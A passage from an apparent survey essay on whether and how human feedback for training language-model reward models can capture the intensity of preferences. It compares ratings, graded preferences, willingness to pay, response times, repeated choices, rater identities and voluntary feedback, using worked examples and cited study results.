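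A randomised rule, however, does better than chance. It picks the higher-scoring paper with a probability that starts at 50% and rises with the gap between the scores. In the example, the gap is 0.8 when the lenient reviewer has the better paper and 0.4 when that reviewer has the worse one, so the rule is more likely to pick the higher-scoring paper when it is the better one. With one of the formulas that Wang and Shah suggest, the rule picks the better paper 54% of the time. So even badly calibrated scores contain information that rankings don't. But the improvement is small, and the proof again assumes that each paper has the same true value for everyone. Wang and Shah also exclude quick crowd tasks, where people's scores may not even match their own rankings.

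That exclusion matters for model responses. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators rated responses from 1 to 7, either one at a time or two side by side. The two sets of ratings were inconsistent about which response was better in 58% of 500 comparisons. Ties and ordinary disagreement probably account for part of this, but the researchers suggest that people also attend to different qualities when they see two responses together.

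Raters may also ignore most of a scale. *IntelliAsk* (2026) asked annotators to grade research questions from 1 to 5 and found, a quarter of the way through, that over 85% of the grades were 1 or 5. When people use a scale like that, the difference between two grades is mostly 4, 0 or −4, which carries little more information than a vote with the option to abstain.

*PRISM* is probably the best-known attempt to collect ratings from a broad public. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers 1,500 people who talked to language models about topics of their choice and rated the answers. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the data, participants came from 75 countries and moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it so that people wouldn't fixate on particular numbers. The dataset links each rating to the rater's ID and detailed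 profile, so researchers can study how individuals use the scale or weight everyone equally.

The design can't separate how people use the rating scale from how much the answers matter to them. Participants wrote their own prompts, and after the first turn they continued with whichever model they had rated highest. Someone who gives high ratings may be generous or may have received better answers. A conversation of average length yields only about nine ratings, which is few for estimating how one person uses the scale. Having everyone also rate a few identical pairs of responses would make it easier to compare people. It would show who gives large numbers on those pairs, but large numbers could still reflect higher stakes, as when a pair involves peanuts and the rater is allergic to them.

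### Grades of preference

Many developers avoid separate scores and have raters grade each comparison instead. What the reward model learns from these grades depends on the loss. Suppose the two peanut lovers give the peanut sauce (A) a grade of 1 and the allergic rater gives soy and ginger (B) a grade of 3, the maximum. Four ways of fitting these grades lead to the following score gaps:

| Loss | Score of A minus score of B | Higher score |
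|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.69 | A |
| Bradley–Terry with the grade as a margin | 1.03 | A |
| Bradley–Terry with the grade as a weight | −0.41 | B |
| Squared error on the grades | −0.33 | B |

The weighted loss treats a grade of 3 like three labels, and the squared error fits the average grade, so both in effect add up the ratings. The margin instead requires the preferred response to win by at least roughly the grade, but each label's pull on the score is limited. When A and B have equal scores, a label with margin m pulls with a force of σ(m), which lies between 0.5 and 1, so a grade of 3 counts only 1.3 times as much as a grade of 1. In the noodle example, the margin even increases the majority's lead, because each of the two peanut lovers' labels also requires a larger gap.

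Meta used this loss in *Llama 2* (2023), which had four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure", and tried margins of up to 3. The margin made the reward model more accurate on pairs where one response was clearly better, and larger margins helped more. It also pushed the scores towards two extremes, which matters because training then amplifies score gaps in the policy.

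Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, ran a more direct comparison. Raters scored two responses separately for helpfulness and then graded the preference between them on a six-step scale without a zero. The team trained Llama-3.1-70B on the same pairs with different losses and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark in which each task has a known better response:

| Training method | From scratch | Starting from the helpfulness model |
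|---|---|---|
| Predict helpfulness scores | 93.0 | – |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The margin added nothing when the model was trained from scratch, and the weight added 1.2 points. That order fits the calculation above, but the benchmark tests only how well a model recognises the better response when there is one. The training data also contained few real conflicts, because the team had filtered out disagreement, as it later did for HelpSteer3-Preference. The filtering raised agreement between raters from 0.489 to 0.878, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of that rise is automatic, because removing grades that disagree always raises agreement, so the raw figure is the better guide to how reliable one rater's grade is.

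The preference grade closely matched the difference between the two separate helpfulness scores, with a correlation of 0.90. But raters chose the grade right after writing down the two scores, so they may have just been keeping their answers consistent. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% still had a clear preference, so the five-point scores didn't capture some differences that raters could see.

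Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, ran a newer test on HelpSteer3-Preference, the successor dataset. They hid one rater's grade for a pair and, if the remaining grades all favoured the same response, checked whether the hidden grade did too. It agreed 96.35% of the time when the visible grades averaged at most 1.5 out of 3 in strength, and in all 3,929 cases when the average was higher.

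The filter on the dataset guarantees the second figure, so that figure can't show that strength means something. Wang and colleagues had removed every HelpSteer3 pair whose three closest grades differed by more than two points. If two raters give a 2, a third who gives a −1 is three points away, so the pair is removed. An opposing grade can survive only if both of the others are 1. Testing whether strong grades predict the next rater's choice would require the unfiltered grades. Khorasani and colleagues conclude only that strength is relevant. They found no evidence that the steps between grades are equal, and they note that a strong grade could reflect either a large difference in value or a difference that is easy to see.

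They also trained models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on labels without a separate reward model, and had an existing reward model judge the answers. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 800 test prompts, DPO with a fixed margin for preference strength won 54.8% of comparisons against plain DPO. SimPO, which ignores strength but corrects for response length, won 58.9%. The paper's own method, which combines margins with a length correction and a learned scale for each prompt, won 65.3%, but only 56.6% without the learned scale. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the fixed margin won 50.6%. Strength grades alone seem to add little in this setting, and other training details matter more.

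There is firmer support for using grades to judge how reliable a label is. In the repeat test of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people stuck with their strong preferences more often than with their slight ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* then kept only the strong preferences to train and test its model. This use of grades is helpful, but it differs from measuring how much someone has at stake, because a rater can be certain that only one of two responses has a typo without caring much about it.

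### Willingness to pay

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) focus on the difference between how often raters prefer an answer and how much better it is. Answers that fix an obvious spelling error or dangerous medical advice might both win nearly 100% of comparisons, and Bradley–Terry would then treat them as equally large improvements. Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters how much money they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one.

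Whitfill and Slocum argue that measures of intensity are needed because no algorithm can always find the preferred model from pairwise labels, however many there are. Their argument doesn't depend on disagreement between people. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to one prompt and model 2 gives the better answer to another. One developer choosing between the models thinks the first prompt matters more, and another thinks the second does. Both would give the same label on every pair of responses, so an algorithm that sees only labels must recommend the same model to both, and it will be wrong for one of them.

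The problem arises only because a model can't give the preferred response to every prompt. If it could, one person's consistent labels would be enough to find those responses. Real training involves trade-offs between prompts because the KL penalty and the size of the network limit what a model can learn. In a DPO run that Whitfill and Slocum tracked, the average loss fell, but loss rose on 27 of 100 validation examples.

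With payments, the developer can add up improvements across prompts. If fixing the medical error is worth $100 and each of two stylistic improvements is worth $0.20, the model that fixes the error is better even though it loses on two prompts out of three. Whitfill and Slocum prove that fitting a reward model to such amounts finds the preferred model if raters answer accurately for every prompt and pair of responses and the value of a dollar stays constant.

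Five hired raters, some undergraduates and some experienced freelancers, gave more than 25,000 judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They stated the most they would be happy to pay but didn't pay it. Some judgements used a reference improvement worth 1 instead of money. The raters reported that adding the amount took 6–10% more time than giving only a preference. That is far less than the extra time in the Mechanical Turk experiments, probably because these raters added one number to a comparison they had already made instead of scoring two responses separately.

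In the first of three experiments, raters judged two imaginary models that differed on only three prompts. They gave a preference and an amount for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. DPO, using only the preferences, favoured the rater's chosen model in 83.3% of 401 cases. A version that used the amounts did so in 90.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. By our calculation from the published percentages, the version using amounts matched the rater's choice in 32 of them and DPO did in 4, and in the other 12 the rater liked both models equally. This is the clearest evidence that people's numbers contain usable information about importance. The result may slightly overstate the method's accuracy, since a rater who has just written down three amounts could add them up to choose a model.

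The second experiment used simulated raters, with an existing reward model supplying the true value of each response. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model either on which response was better or on the exact difference in value. Training on differences raised the average reward by 50% more than training on preferences did. It also did better after 2,000 steps than training on preferences did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that intensities would be worth having even if a developer could collect only a tenth as many of them as preferences. But these intensities contained no error, so the experiment shows how much perfect ratings could help and doesn't test ratings from people.

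The third experiment trained the same kind of model on the real judgements:

| Measure | Preferences only | With amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
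| Wins on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As Whitfill and Slocum hoped, the model trained on amounts does better where more is at stake and worse on style. However, both models rank the responses barely better than chance, and the results vary so much with the KL penalty that they are weak evidence for the size of any benefit. With a weaker penalty (λ = 0.01 instead of 0.1), the unweighted figures are 50% and 65%. With a stronger one (λ = 0.25), both are 34%, which is below chance.

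None of this tests whether ratings help when people disagree. Whitfill and Slocum say they aim to satisfy one preference, the developer's, not to combine the preferences of a population. Each training example has a single rater, and on a small set that several people judged, they agreed about 67% of the time. The researchers also divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. This is sensible for their purpose because all five raters are trying to measure the same thing. In a population, dividing this way would remove the difference between someone with much at stake and someone with little, as it did in the homeowners' association.

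Leaving the dollar amounts as they are would not solve the problem, because a dollar isn't worth the same to everybody. A wealthy rater may offer $5 for a small improvement while a poor one offers $1 for a large one.

### Whether intensities can be compared, and whether they should count

Doubling all of one person's utilities, including the utility of money, wouldn't change their choices. Whitfill and Slocum prove the corresponding result for language models, that two reward functions express the same preference between models exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant for each prompt. One person's preferences can therefore show that peanuts matter five times as much to them as ginger does, but not that peanuts matter five times as much to them as to somebody else.

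A sceptic could conclude that the figures in the noodle example, +1, +1 and −5, have no factual meaning. Someone who thinks intensities are comparable would answer that choices aren't the only evidence of intensity. An allergic reaction can put a person in hospital, and we know enough about that experience and about eating a slightly duller sauce to say which is worse, even if nobody can defend the exact ratio of five to one. This answer is convincing for allergies, but much less so for a disagreement about whether a model should give religious or secular advice, where there is no injury and both sides may report the strongest feeling the scale allows.

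Refusing to compare people doesn't avoid the problem either. A developer who counts labels to maximise welfare assumes that the two sides care equally on average, and one who divides by the standard deviation assumes that everyone has the same stakes. Both assumptions are comparisons between people, though they may be reasonable and are certainly easier to explain to the public than a table of personal weights.

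Even someone who accepts the comparisons may not want to act on them. Adding up intensities gives more influence to people who feel strongly, whatever they feel strongly about. If a few raters are outraged that a model helps people of another faith write prayers, their outrage could outweigh the mild benefit to everyone who uses the feature. Many people would say that this kind of intensity should count for nothing and the allergic rater's should count in full, but a rating records both as a large number. A safety rule could protect the allergic rater and leave matters of taste to an equal vote, but somebody would have to decide in advance which issues are matters of safety and which are matters of taste.

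Azrieli and colleagues acknowledge that adding up everyone's utility is only one standard. They mention Pareto efficiency, which rules out an option only if another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. It doesn't require comparing people's welfare, but it can't decide between the recipes in the noodle example, since switching from either one to the other would make somebody worse off. They also point out that giving people's welfare unequal weights can strengthen or cancel the differences that make intensity useful.

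This choice matters a lot in the pool example. If welfare is the plain sum of the members' values, unanimity loses nearly half of the welfare the association could achieve. If the association measures each member's welfare in units of that member's own standard deviation, so that everyone's typical stakes count the same, unanimity gives the best decision in every case and ignoring intensity loses no welfare.

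## Recovering intensity without asking for ratings

One rater's 10 may mean the same as another's 1, which makes ratings hard to compare between people. A developer could instead leave the question as it is (which response is better?) and infer intensity from how people behave when they answer it. There are four main ways to do this:

| What the developer collects | Why it might reveal intensity | What has to be true |
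|---|---|---|
| The time each choice takes | People decide faster when they care more | Everyone is equally cautious |
| Several choices from each rater | People choose more consistently when they care more | Everyone's choices are equally noisy |
| The identity of each rater | The developer can weight raters by their stakes | The developer can find out the stakes |
| Labels from volunteers only | People take the trouble more often when they care more | Responding is equally easy for both sides |

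### Response time

Psychologists often describe quick choices with the drift-diffusion model. A rater comparing A with B gathers noisy evidence, and a running total of that evidence starts at zero. It drifts towards A or B at a speed v, the rater's utility difference, while also jittering at random. The rater picks A when the total reaches +b and B when it reaches −b. A high b means a cautious rater, who waits for more evidence. The model implies

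P(rater picks A) = σ(2bv)

average decision time = (b/v) · tanh(bv)

The first line is the Bradley–Terry model with choice sharpness β = 2b, so a developer who ignores the times is using the standard method. In the second line, tanh(bv) is close to 1 when a rater strongly prefers A, so the average time is roughly b/v, distance divided by speed. With b = 1.25, a rater with a utility difference of 1 takes 1.06 units of time on average and picks the preferred response 92% of the time. A rater with a difference of 5 takes 0.25 units and almost always picks the preferred response. A rater with a difference of 50 would be no more consistent, but would be about ten times as fast.

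Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, turn this into an estimate of average utility. They give each choice a weight that depends on its time, count it as positive for A and negative for B, and take the average. For fast choices the weight is close to b/t − 1/b, where t is the time taken. The first term is the speed, and the second corrects for people who were fast by luck. With b = 1.25 the weights are:

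| Decision time | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the choice | 4.2 | 1.7 | 0.47 | 0.04 |

A single weight is a poor estimate of one person's utility difference, but its expected value equals that difference. The average weight over many people therefore approaches the population's average utility difference, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. Labels alone cannot guarantee this. In a large population with the preferences of the three noodle raters, the peanut sauce wins 62% of comparisons, but the average weight approaches (1 + 1 − 5)/3 = −1, which correctly favours soy and ginger. We calculate that about 45 timed labels would put the estimate two standard errors below zero if the developer knew b.

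Timing responses doesn't always reduce the number of labels needed. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters gain 0.1 and 40% lose 0.5, most plain labels already favor the better option at β = 1, and about 865 are enough to establish this. The estimate based on timed labels would need about 2,650. At β = 20, however, no number of plain labels gives the right answer, but about 28 timed labels would.

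The developer doesn't have to know b in advance. Over very short times, drift has little effect compared with random jitter, so the frequency of extremely fast choices depends mainly on the distance to the boundary. Echenique and colleagues use this to estimate b from the times alone. They prove that the estimated average still approaches the true one as the data grow, provided that utility differences have an upper limit or follow a bell curve. To handle many different responses, they assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features and fit the average weights by linear regression. With more data, the method's distortion falls to 1, below the c(β) that applies when each rater gives one untimed label.

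They tested the estimator on simulated raters who follow the model exactly. The simplest test used up to a million choices, with an average utility difference of 0.25 and b set to 1.25. The timed estimate kept improving with more data, and having to estimate b made it only moderately worse. The Bradley–Terry estimate stopped improving. When utility differences are spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.75, we calculate that it settles at 0.223, which is 11% too low but has the right sign. The labels alone would therefore still have led to the right response in this test.

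The only test on real choices used data from a psychology experiment in which 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller sum today and $10 after a delay of up to a year. Echenique and colleagues fitted each person's choices separately, averaged the results, and then tried to recover that average from anonymous samples. They could compare only the trade-off between money and delay, not the overall size of the preferences. With 5,000 choices, the estimate using response times had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 to the target (1 is a perfect match), an error of about 3.6 degrees. Bradley–Terry levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, or 6.3 to 6.8 degrees. The improvement is small, and people can compare sums of money much faster than they can compare two essays. According to the paper, standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response times.

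The method depends on every rater having the same level of caution, b. If raters differ in caution and give one label each, the developer can't tell a cautious rater with a strong preference from a hasty one with a weak preference. Echenique and colleagues prove that their estimate of b then approaches the value for the least cautious rater. Suppose the two peanut lovers have b = 1.25 and the allergic rater has b = 2.5. The allergic rater takes twice as long as the method expects, so their −5 counts as about −1.9. The total is then 1 + 1 − 1.9 = +0.1 instead of −3, and the peanut sauce wins. If caution depends on something the developer can observe, such as the type of task, estimating b separately for each type solves the problem.

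Reading time is another obstacle. A rater may need a minute to read two answers and a few seconds to decide between them, so small differences in reading speed could hide differences in decision time. Echenique and colleagues can subtract a delay that is the same for everyone, but they leave delays that vary between people to future work. They suggest adding response length as a feature.

Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, list other reasons why a choice may be fast. People differ in speed, which a developer can partly correct by timing everyone on the same baseline question. Questions also differ in complexity. Choosing a trip to Paris plus one dollar over the same trip without the dollar is quick because the comparison is easy, even though hardly anyone cares about the dollar. A typo in one of two otherwise identical answers would make that choice quick for the same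 reason. Some people decide by instinct where others deliberate. A rater who learned that fast clicks count for more would also click fast.

Developers who don't trust the drift-diffusion model can use a more cautious test from *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018). The test assumes little more than that people choose faster when their preferences are stronger, and the paper reviews evidence for this in decisions about colours, risk and delayed payments. Suppose most raters pick A, and at every moment at least as many have picked A as have picked B. Then for every level of intensity, at least as many people favour A at least that strongly as favour B at least that strongly, so the average can't favour B. In the noodle case, the allergic rater answers first and picks B, so the condition fails. This gives the developer a reason not to trust the majority on this pair, but it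 doesn't show that B is better.

### Several choices from the same rater

Imagine two populations comparing noodle recipes, where each pair has one recipe with peanuts and one without. In the first, everyone is indifferent and picks at random. In the second, half the raters always want peanuts and half never do. Either way, the peanut recipe wins half of all comparisons. If each rater judges two such pairs and the developer records that both labels came from one person, the difference is obvious:

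| | Peanuts both times | Peanuts once | Peanuts never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Half for, half against | 50% | 0% | 50% |

As Halpern and colleagues report, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis proved that one comparison per rater cannot separate such populations when people choose with Bradley–Terry noise. They propose asking for preferences among three responses instead. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes the accompanying training method, which alternates between estimating each rater's type and improving a separate policy for each type. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises the possibility that an even split includes people who have no preference but had to pick something. Allowing ties would distinguish these people from raters who do have a preference.

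Two labels linked to the same rater show how divided people are, but not always which side has more at stake. The two populations from the discussion of win rates, with β = 1, are an example. Both split evenly between A and B, but A is better on average in population 1 and worse in population 2. If each rater judges two equivalent pairs, 29% of raters in both populations pick A twice and 29% pick B twice. With three pairs, the results differ. In population 1, 19.7% of raters pick A three times and 17.3% pick B three times, and these percentages are reversed in population 2.

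The reason is visible in the formula that turns choices back into utility. Let g be a rater's probability of picking A, minus one half. The rater's utility difference is

(1/β) · [ 4g + (16/3)·g³ + (64/5)·g⁵ + … ]

Single labels reveal only the average of g, which is zero in both populations. With three labels per rater, we can also estimate the average of g³ by scoring each label +1/2 for A and −1/2 for B, multiplying each rater's three scores, and averaging the products. For population 1, the terms up to g³ give an estimate of 0.064, compared with a true average gain of 0.115. Five labels per rater would raise the estimate to 0.090. But these averages are small and noisy, and we calculate that determining the sign reliably from three labels each would take about 2,600 raters. The method also requires every rater to have the same β, because otherwise careful raters can look like raters with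 strong preferences.

Under stronger assumptions, *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) recovers much more from two comparisons per rater, namely the entire distribution of preferences in the population. It assumes that a rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's known features, and that the developer can construct a pair of responses that differs in any chosen combination of features, for example only in peanuts. One graded comparison, which asks raters only whether they strongly prefer a given response, would also be enough for almost any definition of "strongly", but that amounts to asking for a rating.

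Once the distribution is known, developers can pursue goals other than average utility. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but risk-adjusted welfare subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. With a multiple of one half, the first response scores 2 and the second 1.5. Nash welfare, the average logarithm of utility, also favours the first (0.69 against 0.55), but it requires all utilities to be positive. For a model that offers several answers at once, Ge and colleagues measure the average utility people get from their favourite.

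This doesn't recover differences in stakes, because Ge and colleagues scale every rater's feature weights to the same length. In their model, someone with a great deal to lose and someone who barely cares differ only in what they want. The scaling is much like dividing each rater's ratings by their standard deviation, and it explains why one comparison per rater is enough to maximise average welfare in the model. Collecting two comparisons per rater instead of three can also greatly increase the number of raters needed to measure how lopsided opinion is. With ten features, the paper's bound on that number is proportional to 10² if each rater gives three labels and to 11¹¹ if each gives two.

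A developer can also show three responses at once and ask for the best. Suppose two recipes contain peanuts and one doesn't, and the half of the raters who want peanuts like both peanut recipes equally. Every pairwise comparison then splits evenly, as it would if everyone's tastes for the three recipes were unrelated. But when all three appear together, the peanut-free recipe comes first for half the raters in the divided population, compared with only a third if tastes are unrelated.

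Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that best-of-three choices determine how utilities for different items correlate across people, which pairwise labels cannot do. They assume that utilities follow a multivariate normal distribution, and they fix its overall scale by convention. In simulations with strongly correlated tastes, their model predicted a person's next choice 79% of the time, against 50% for a multi-option version of Bradley–Terry. The gain on real data was modest, with 68% against 66% on one set of sushi rankings and almost no improvement on ratings of jokes and films.

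The model of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues is more useful for assembling a menu than for picking one dish. For a menu of two, the standard model chose fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which mostly please the same people. Their model chose ordinary tuna and sea urchin, a divisive item, and more people found their favourite on the menu. For a single response, though, the model's bell curve assumption rules out the noodle problem. The curve is symmetric, so the majority on any pair always agrees with the average, and a few people with an extreme dislike can't outweigh many with a mild preference.

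### Keeping track of who gave each label

If each label comes with a rater ID, the developer can fit a separate reward model for each person or type of person. Individual raters seldom give enough labels to train a whole model, so personalised methods share most of the model across raters. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn a few common components, perhaps one for brevity and one for caution, and estimate from a handful of choices how much each person values each component. Other methods group raters by demographics or by similar choices and train one reward model per group.

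These models are good at learning what people want but much worse at learning how much they want it. With β = 1, a rater who finds the peanut recipe worse by 3 has a 30% chance of rejecting it in all 25 comparisons. The chance is 85% for a rater who finds it worse by 5, and a rater who finds it worse by 10 is almost certain to reject it every time. After 25 straight rejections, 3, 5, 10 and even 50 are therefore all reasonable estimates of how much worse the rater finds it.

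Developers might therefore prefer to set weights directly. If the allergic rater's label counts five times and the other two count once each, the fitted gap in the noodle example changes from log(2/1) = 0.69 to log(2/5) = −0.92, and soy and ginger wins. This is a weighted majority vote, which did as well as ratings could in the homeowners' association example. The association knew who lived beside the pool, and a developer would need comparable knowledge of its raters. Each likely source of that knowledge has a drawback. Raters could declare an allergy, but if a declaration earns extra weight, people have a reason to invent one. Past choices show how consistent a rater is, but consistency may reflect careful labeling rather than a strong stake in the outcome. Experts could decide which groups a topic affects most, but they would then hold much of the power that the vote was meant to share.

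Existing methods for weighting crowdworkers don't help, and could do harm. *Users as Annotators* describes methods, dating back to Dawid and Skene in 1979, that estimate the correct labels and each worker's error rate together. Workers who often contradict the others get a high error rate and so a low weight. This is appropriate when a question has one correct answer, but when raters are judging peanut sauce, it counts an allergic rater's disagreement as error and gives that rater less weight.

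Keeping raters' identities also reduces their privacy, to a degree that depends on the method. A developer can link a rater's labels using a random code instead of a name, but a long enough series of choices can still reveal an allergy or a religion. Weighting people by their stakes requires collecting such facts deliberately. Methods that use response times or voluntary labels need no identifiers.

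Some people will object, on grounds of equal treatment, to any system that officially counts one rater's opinion five times as much as another's, even if it raises total welfare. Attaching the extra weight to a situation rather than to a person may be easier to defend. For example, anyone with an allergy could get extra weight on recipes that contain the allergen, but one vote like everyone else on whether answers should be short.

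The conflict disappears if the model can give different people different answers, as in groupwise learning, because nobody then has to compare how strongly those people feel. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow what people see and reinforce their existing views. Personalisation also can't settle questions that need one answer for everybody, such as whether the model should help users write about a named private person.

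### Letting people decide whether to respond

In voting theory, one way to count intensity without names, ratings or timers is to make voting voluntary and slightly inconvenient. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, 2015) analyses this method. Each person privately knows how inconvenient voting is for them, such as how much time it takes, and votes only if the expected gain outweighs the inconvenience. The expected gain is the person's intensity multiplied by the chance that one vote changes the result.

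In a large electorate that chance is tiny, so only people with costs close to zero vote. If low costs are spread evenly and are unrelated to opinions, someone who cares five times as much is five times as likely to turn out. The expected number of votes for each side is then proportional to

(number of supporters) × (their average intensity) × (chance that one more vote for that side is decisive)

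The product of the first two factors is the side's total stakes, which a utilitarian would want to count. The third factor favours the side that is behind, because its next vote is more likely to create or break a tie. This narrows the margin but can't reverse it. If the side with larger total stakes were behind, the three factors together would give it more votes, so it would not be behind. Under fairly general conditions, simple majority therefore picks the option with higher total welfare in almost every large election.

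Krishna and Morgan also show that simple majority is the only threshold with this property. When everyone votes, the designer has to set the threshold according to how much each side cares on average. With voluntary voting, the designer doesn't need to do this, because people vote only if they care enough to take the trouble, so turnout already reflects how much each side cares.

Paid raters label whatever appears on the screen, so their participation doesn't indicate how strongly they feel. Feedback buttons in a product are closer to the theory. Suppose the chance that a user responds is 1% for each unit of intensity, and 3,000 users with the preferences of the noodle raters compare the two recipes. The 2,000 who mildly like peanuts provide 20 labels, and the 1,000 with an allergy provide 50. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would then favour soy and ginger without any change to its loss function.

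Users are unlikely to respond for the reason Krishna and Morgan assume, which is that their response might decide the outcome. With millions of users, one click has practically no chance of doing so, and few people think about training when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But the counts would be the same if people clicked out of annoyance or delight, as long as the urge to click grew in proportion to what was at stake for them.

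That proportion could easily fail to hold. People may complain more readily than they praise, and heavy users have more chances to click. An organised campaign can make responding almost effortless for one side. People also can't respond to harm they haven't noticed. Giving every user equal total weight would correct for heavy use but also remove part of the signal.

A developer could check some of this by also asking a random sample of users and getting nearly all of them to answer. In the noodle example, the random sample would favour the peanut sauce by 2 to 1, while the volunteers would oppose it by 5 to 2. The odds differ by a factor of five, which is how much more the allergic users care. If both sides find it equally easy to respond, a designer can use this comparison to estimate the ratio of average intensities needed to set the threshold for a vote, without asking anyone for a rating.
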